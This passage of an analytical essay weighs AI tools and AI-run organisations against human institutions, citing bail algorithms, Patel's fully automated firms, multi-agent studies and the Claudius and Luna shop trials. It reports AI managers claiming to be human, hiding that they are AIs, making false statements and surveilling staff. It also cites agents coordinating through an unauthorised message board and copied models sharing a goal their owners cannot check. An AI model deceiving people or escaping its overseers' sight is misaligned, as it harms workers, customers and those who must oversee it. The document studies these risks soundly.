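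For a machine's advice to affect decisions, the officials who receive it also have to accept it. The judge in Wisconsin departed from the tool's recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where he or she saw it. One judge decides each bail case, so advising more judges can't make up for a recommendation that judge rejects.

A recommendation can still influence a judge who doubts its accuracy. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 50% more common. Albright argues that the recommendation protects a judge's reputation, because if the defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm advised release. If that is right, the algorithm already has a little of the authority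 that Patel considers the main source of power. The court gave it this authority by adopting it and could withdraw it at any time.

### Better steps and better institutions

The recruitment experiment comes closest to a comparison with an institution, because it measured the whole organisation's results, including which recruits were still at work a month later. But it compared the firm using AI interviewers with the same firm using human ones. People still wrote the interview guide, judged the applicants and made the offers. The other machines did an even smaller share of the surrounding work. The bail algorithm would have replaced one prediction in a long criminal process, the Habermas Machine wrote a document, and the Democratic AI chose a rule for a game that people had designed.

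Each of these machines improved, or could have improved, on what people did at one step, but none outperformed an institution. The improvement often required only modest capability. In the New York simulation, an old statistical formula was enough to beat the judges. Improving a single step can still affect many people. Kleinberg and colleagues note that American local jails held over 750,000 people at any one time, so if a tenth of them could safely have waited at home, over 75,000 fewer people would have been in jail.

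However, time saved at one step can be partly lost at a later one. The AI could interview applicants almost at once, but recruiters then took about twice as long to review its interviews as those conducted by humans, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The firm could remove that delay by letting a machine review the interviews too, and then perhaps make the offers and deal with new employees who failed to turn up, but each addition would leave fewer people to notice when an earlier step had gone wrong.

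## Organisations made of AI agents

If the recruitment firm kept giving steps to machines, it would eventually have no human recruiters left to manage. Some writers think an organisation like this would have a great advantage over any human one. People who work together have to train, inform and motivate one another, which takes social understanding. Copies of one AI system could start with the same knowledge and goals, so they might work well together even if they understood people poorly.

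### The principal-agent problem

Human organisations spend much of their effort on what economists call the principal-agent problem. It arises when a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, who has different interests and knows more about how the work is going. AI developers use "agent" to mean an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.

Suppose a boiler engineer could spend an extra half-hour on each visit looking for leaks. This would save his employer £50 in later repairs, but he would want at least £20 for the trouble. On a fixed wage he gains nothing by looking, and his employer can't easily tell whether he did. The employer could give him at least 40% of the savings, pay someone to inspect his work, or try to hire engineers who take pride in doing the job properly. Hiring well may be the cheapest option, but it requires a manager who judges character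 well.

An AI system whose only goal was the firm's profit would look for leaks whenever this saved more than it cost. The firm would not have to reward it, watch it or keep up its morale. Unlike the café managers in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, it would not need to own the ovens to have enough reason to learn what customers wanted.

### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related brain emulations whose members would accept deletion to serve the group's aims. Brain emulations are software models that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work.

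A group like this could save a copy of a worker at her most alert, run it for a short task and then delete it, so that nobody worked tired. Shulman thought this might increase output several times over for jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and keep only the ones that learned best.

Copying would help with loyalty too. Every copy starts with the motives of the saved original, so developers could test some copies in staged situations and inspect their software before using others. They could also replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience changed its values. An employer hiring a person has to rely on interviews and references, and the person's loyalty may fade over time.

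Shulman applied the argument to governments as well as firms. Copies of one emulation could staff a whole bureaucracy or police force without their views diverging. He pointed out that this could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

Today's language models are easy to copy and reset, but unlike emulations of people, they don't necessarily have human social understanding. An emulation of a tactful person would be tactful, so Shulman's groups would have that understanding whether they needed it or not. Resetting is also a drawback in work with the public, since a social worker who forgot each family at the end of the day would be much less useful to them. Shulman allowed for saving a new version after a copy had learned something, but that version would also keep any change in the copy's values.

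### Fully automated firms

Patel applies similar reasoning to the descendants of language models in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to what a large number of them could do together.

Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow what 200,000 employees are doing, so he relies on reports that others have filtered. If each layer of management passed on 90% of what mattered, only 59% would remain after five layers (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Patel imagines an AI chief executive that replaces Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself. The copies review every product and answer every customer, and a central system then absorbs what they have learned. They exchange their internal data directly, so Patel expects almost no misunderstandings between them.

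The firm could also copy a whole team that worked well together, or copy itself. Patel takes this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best companies don't multiply until they fill every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people or the culture they have built up.

Patel then asks why such a firm would buy anything from another. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because organising work inside a company is sometimes cheaper than buying it on the market. If AI made organising work internally much cheaper, firms should grow. But Patel doesn't think one firm would necessarily take over the economy, because even a brilliant internal plan needs the outside test of profits and losses.

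He also expects the principal-agent problem to get worse between shareholders and managers. The AI managers would know nearly everything about the firm, while its shareholders would know no more than they do now. Shareholders who suspected the managers of pursuing some other goal would have a hard time checking.

Patel is only 25% confident in this picture, which assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can. The firm he describes could therefore deal with customers and regulators as well as people do. His argument about copies would hold for much less capable AI. Even systems that were poor at reading human faces could share their files and pursue the same target, so a firm could do without social understanding among its own agents long before it could do without it in dealing with outsiders.

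### Whether shared goals are enough

The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, pointed out that agents can coordinate poorly even when their values match perfectly. Two removal men who both want to get a piano upstairs can still pull in different directions.

Hanson also doubted that copies could both specialise and stay the same. Once copies have adapted to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge them again, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Patel's central system depends on solving this problem. Hanson thought that contracts and property rights would bring most of the gains from cooperation, at much less cost than making everyone want the same thing. He accepted that workers trained for one kind of task would probably be copies of the same emulation and would coordinate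 somewhat more easily.

Identical copies are also bad at catching each other's mistakes, which is one of the main things human groups do well. If n reviewers estimate something and their errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of their estimates is as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent reviewers:

equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A hundred copies are worth about two independent reviewers if the correlation between them is 0.5, and about nine if it is 0.1. A firm could lower the correlation by using models from different developers, but they would not start with the same knowledge and goals, so the firm would have to coordinate them in some other way.

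Some institutions need members with different goals. A court hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer because each has a reason to find what the other would leave out, and a company's auditors are supposed to be independent of its managers. If copies of one model filled every role in such an institution, it would run more smoothly but do its job less well.

Copies of a model may also share a goal that isn't their owner's. Developers can't specify in advance what an AI system should do in every situation, just as an employer can't write a contract that covers everything, so training may give a model the wrong goal. Every copy would then have that goal, whereas a human firm with one dishonest clerk usually has honest ones who may notice.

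### Groups of agents at work

Developers already arrange AI agents into teams with planners, reviewers and managers. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls these teams a "partial organizational analogue". Like people, the agents have to divide work and combine the results, but they depend on prompts, shared memory and permissions rather than trust, careers and professional pride. They typically fail by losing information when one agent hands work to another. For example, a summary may leave out a doubt expressed in the original, and the next agent then treats the claim as fact.

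Liu compared seven ways of organising agents in a simulation of 8,000 office tasks. Chains, hierarchies and committees, all familiar from human organisations, were less efficient than a single agent. The committee's efficiency fell almost to zero because its members mostly repeated each other's errors. A system that chose a different arrangement for each task was 89% more efficient than one agent. However, no language model performed the tasks, and the results partly reflect Liu's assumptions about the penalty for each handoff and how closely agents' errors would match.

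Tests with real models gave a different ranking. They covered software repair, questions about long documents, legal review and summaries of research. Liu measured efficiency as:

efficiency = quality × chance of success ÷ (1 + λ × cost)

Here the cost includes computing, checking and passing information between agents, and λ sets how much it counts. These are the results for three small commercial models taken together:

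| Arrangement | Quality | Successful runs | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 92.0 | 12 of 12 | 81.4 |
| Agents working in a chain | 89.0 | 10 of 12 | 39.9 |
| Agents with a shared record | 94.1 | 12 of 12 | 45.1 |
| Arrangement chosen for each task | 92.6 | 12 of 12 | 53.6 |

The arrangement that performed best in the simulation was about a third less efficient than a single agent here. But there were only twelve runs, and the single agent already did so well that a team had little room to improve on it. With two weaker models, a chain of agents produced better work than one agent, though at a higher cost. Running a ministry is a much larger job than any of these tasks, so the results are weak evidence about whether a thousand agents could do it. They suggest that adding agents can bring back some of the coordination overhead that copies were supposed to avoid.

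### Organisational difficulty

Better evidence is lacking partly because few tests of AI resemble work inside an organisation. In *Harder than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's technical difficulty from its organisational difficulty. After a merger, for instance, someone in human resources may have to work out when each employee's service officially began. The arithmetic is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and several former employees, some of whom disagree and some of whom can't share what they know.

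Barres and colleagues looked for six features of organisational work in 522 prominent AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The features include knowledge that other people hold, limits on who may decide what, and colleagues with conflicting interests. Only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23%, claimed to include any of the six, and 81 separately measured performance on at least one. Just 27 involved authority, usually as a written rule, and only four required the AI to use something that a colleague knew.

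An AI model classified the benchmarks from published descriptions, so it may have missed features that the descriptions left out. The share is also rising, to about a third of the benchmarks published in 2026. Even so, a high score on most well-known tests shows that a model can do a task once somebody has supplied the facts and the permission to act. In many offices, getting the facts and permission is harder than doing the task.

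Barres and colleagues expect groups of AI agents to have their own organisational difficulties. Agents with different knowledge and roles must, like people, work out who knows what and who can overrule whom. Barres and colleagues cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) as early evidence that such groups have problems of design and coordination. They also cite METR, which evaluates AI systems, on a July 2026 incident in which around 1,200 agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

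### An AI shopkeeper

The longest-running trials of AI in charge of a business began with a small shop selling from a fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, a version of the company's model Claude, ran the shop. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, supplied the goods and filled the shelves.

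The shop lost money in its first phase, in early 2025. Anthropic listed five ways in which Claudius did worse than a human manager would, and most had little to do with understanding people. Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up their price. It rarely raised prices when demand was high, and it didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

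Claudius's clearest social error was giving a discount to almost anyone who argued for one. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. It also claimed for a time to be a person in a blue blazer, which is hard to classify as either kind of error.

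In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including records of its customers and of what it had paid for each item. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business added machines in New York and London. Anthropic concluded that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, since checklists help workers avoid mistakes that others have made. Results may also have improved because many customers had grown tired of asking for deals.

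Anthropic also put Claudius under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite its chief executive. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, both were ready to sign until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. An agent that only designed merchandise was more useful, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

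Better records and procedures fixed many of the commercial errors. Social errors were prominent among those that remained. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim and ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

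These customers were unusually hard to handle because many were trying to trick the system for fun. Anthropic blames many of the problems on training that made the models too eager to help. That is different from failing to understand people, since a shopkeeper can know that a customer is taking advantage and still give in. Wall Street Journal reporters later tested a version of the shop and manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

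### A shop with human staff

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the project grew into AI-run shops and cafés within a year. One of the shops, Andon Market in San Francisco, has human employees and an AI manager called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says the founders of Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and a shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The founders say they want to find out what such systems can't yet do, so they don't count losses as a failure.

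KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose staff by itself. Luna also found decorators online, gave them instructions by telephone and paid them.

Luna made ordinary planning mistakes when it ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for the busy weekend. It also made mistakes in how it treated people. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Luna didn't always tell applicants it was an AI. One applicant apologised because she couldn't see her interviewer's face, and asked about the camera. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, mentions false statements by Luna and surveillance of employees, though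 a machine wrote the summary.

In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder. This looks more like a failure of memory than of social understanding, and plenty of human managers put off such conversations too. But the other staff would have noticed that the rule went unenforced for weeks.

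The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of Bloomberg's report. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone comes to about $250. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot said in a headline about a reporter's visit that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

One shop can't show how well AI manages shops in general, especially as many new shops lose money under human managers and nobody opened a similar human-run shop for comparison. The founders also plan to switch to better models as they appear. So far, though, no trial of an AI-run business has come close to showing that it outperforms a well-run human business, even at a scale far smaller than an institution's.

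### The boundary with people

If agents improve, they could probably take over many of an institution's internal functions, such as passing on information, training new workers, checking routine work and making sure each department knows what the others have promised. Copies of an agent don't need meetings to keep up morale and don't resent each other's promotions, so an institution made of them could do without much of the social understanding that human managers use.

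How much time an organisation saves by using AI agents depends on how much of the work is internal. Suppose a planning office takes 100 days to decide an application, with 60 days of work inside the office and 40 days of waiting for the applicant and the neighbours to reply. If agents did the inside work 50 times as fast, it would take 1.2 days and the whole process would take 41.2, which is less than two and a half times as fast as before. Even faster agents could save at most another 1.2 days.

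Outsiders also have to accept the organisation. Andon Market's founders signed its lease, and their company legally employs the staff. When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the pay. In the office shop, staff stacked the shelves and also had to help Claudius out of difficult situations with customers. Both AIs relied on the standing of the people behind them, and on those people's social understanding when their own was not enough.

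Liu expects most organisations to need a deliberate arrangement for connecting agents with people. It would specify what evidence agents must provide with their work, what they may do without permission and where a person has to decide. For example, a law firm could have agents review its contracts, but its lawyers would still be responsible for the advice. Such an arrangement takes time, and a firm that had removed most of its staff might no longer have anyone who knew the work well enough to check it.

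A payroll company could probably use agents for most of its work, because it handles standard records and its customers mainly want the right amount to arrive on the right day. It would still have to deal with workers who insist that their hours are wrong. A family court has far less to gain from smooth cooperation among its staff, because most of its difficulties come from parents who don't share a goal with the court or with each other.
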